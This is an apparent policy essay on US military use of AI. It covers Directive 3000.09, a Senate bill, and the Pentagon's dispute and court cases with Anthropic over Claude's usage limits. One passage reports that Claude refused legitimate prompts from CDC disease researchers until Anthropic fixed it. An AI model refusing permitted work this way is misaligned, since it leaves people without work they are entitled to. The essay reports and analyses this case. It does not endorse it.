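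*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by early September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would act before thinking through the consequences and wrote to Hegseth to ask what he was considering. Horowitz was less concerned, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons.

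Congress could write some of these limits into law. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI:

- to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon;
- to track people or groups in the United States whose activities the constitution protects;
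- to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, and it is uncertain whether a final law will include these provisions.

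The bill's rule on planning attacks would make the most difference to decision support. The directive applies its phrase about human judgement to the design of weapons, whereas the bill would apply it to planning, the purpose of platforms like Maven. But the bill, like the directive, doesn't specify what that judgement must involve. An officer who approves a list of targets without looking at recent images might comply, unless the law or the Pentagon's own rules set a minimum, such as a check against evidence that the software didn't supply.

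### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

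Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had not treated these restrictions as a security risk.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft clauses by email.

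Relations got worse after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation, and Michael later wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the ethics of the operation or something else. Before the Pentagon took action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

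At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin noted, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

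Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, in a statement that also affirmed the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

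### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

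| Date in 2026 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for a review |
| 26 March | Lin rules for Anthropic at an early stage | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the label during the case |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down one label, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | |
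| 25 September | | The judges uphold the other label, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

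The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The law Lin considered covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government first suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but offered no evidence that it could. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down, and can't see what users type. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the government in the press. Lin held that the measures were illegal retaliation for speech.

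The 2018 law before the appeals court is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, interpreted the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two judges did not think Anthropic's lack of a remote switch settled the matter, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

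Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". She said a contractor who openly enforces its terms isn't engaged in subversion. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

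The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law she applied, so both courts could be right on that point. But they disagree directly about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The majority's concern about future versions is real but a weak reason for singling out one company, because every supplier of a language model shapes the next version, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability and opacity are reasons to distrust Claude in an intelligence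 system, they are stronger reasons not to let it, or any model like it, choose whom to kill.

### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how "these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that it wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. A drug company that has never tested a medicine on children can reasonably refuse to sell it for use in children, even if the law would allow the sale. A model that summarises reports well may be bad at telling a rocket launcher from a truck full of pipes, and its maker may be the first to find out.

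This supports a limit that lasts until the model improves, which fits Anthropic's stated objection that AI is *not yet* reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could reply that it runs its own tests and knows much more about weapons and battlefields, but its case in court rested on other grounds. That would be a good reply if the Pentagon had tested Claude for this purpose and published results showing that Anthropic was wrong.

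The argument from expertise is weaker for surveillance. Amodei did raise a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He may well be right, but what the law should forbid is a political question, and an AI company has no special authority on it.

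The Pentagon's best argument starts from that point. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure how they will be able to use its product. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer under time pressure would also have to know which model each system used.

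Michael's most worrying example is a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide has no time for such a call. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage terms.

Amodei had also conceded the main principle when he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell its product for one use doesn't control the army, provided the army can buy from somebody else, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose a different supplier, but much less support for a label designed for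 saboteurs, or for an order that contractors stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

The argument also depends on who decides what is lawful. No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress, so in practice "any lawful use" left much of the decision to the officials who wanted that freedom. Their claim to speak for the voters would be stronger if Congress had set the limits. Horowitz suggests that Congress pass a law putting people at the centre of decisions to use force.

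### A limit in the contract

Anthropic's two restrictions were promises by the customer. Lin described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means to enforce. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, the Pentagon could have started building Claude into an autonomous weapon the next day, using the same copy of the model that was already summarising intelligence. Its engineers would have had to connect the model to sensors and a weapon, and it might have performed badly, but nobody would have had to make it more intelligent.

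A narrow classifier's design limits its uses, so no contract could have turned SKYNET's random forest into a program for flying drones or reading Americans' emails. A general-purpose model is valuable because its design rules out so little. Anyone who wants to prevent a particular use therefore has to rely mostly on rules about what people may do with it.

Training can build some limits into a model. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. The case shows that a supplier can make a model refuse a whole subject, but that such a limit is crude, since it blocked people whose job is to study disease.

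A trained refusal would be even worse at distinguishing decision support from an autonomous weapon. Suppose a model receives a list of vehicles and a request to rank them by threat. The request may be identical whether the answer goes to an analyst's screen or straight to a gun. The second case is an autonomous weapon because of what happens after the model answers, and that isn't in the model's input. The engineers who build the connection can check where the answer goes, as can an inspector with the right to examine their work.

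A contract also covers only one supplier's model. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic's refusal kept only its own model out of two uses, and the Pentagon remained free to pursue both with another company's model.
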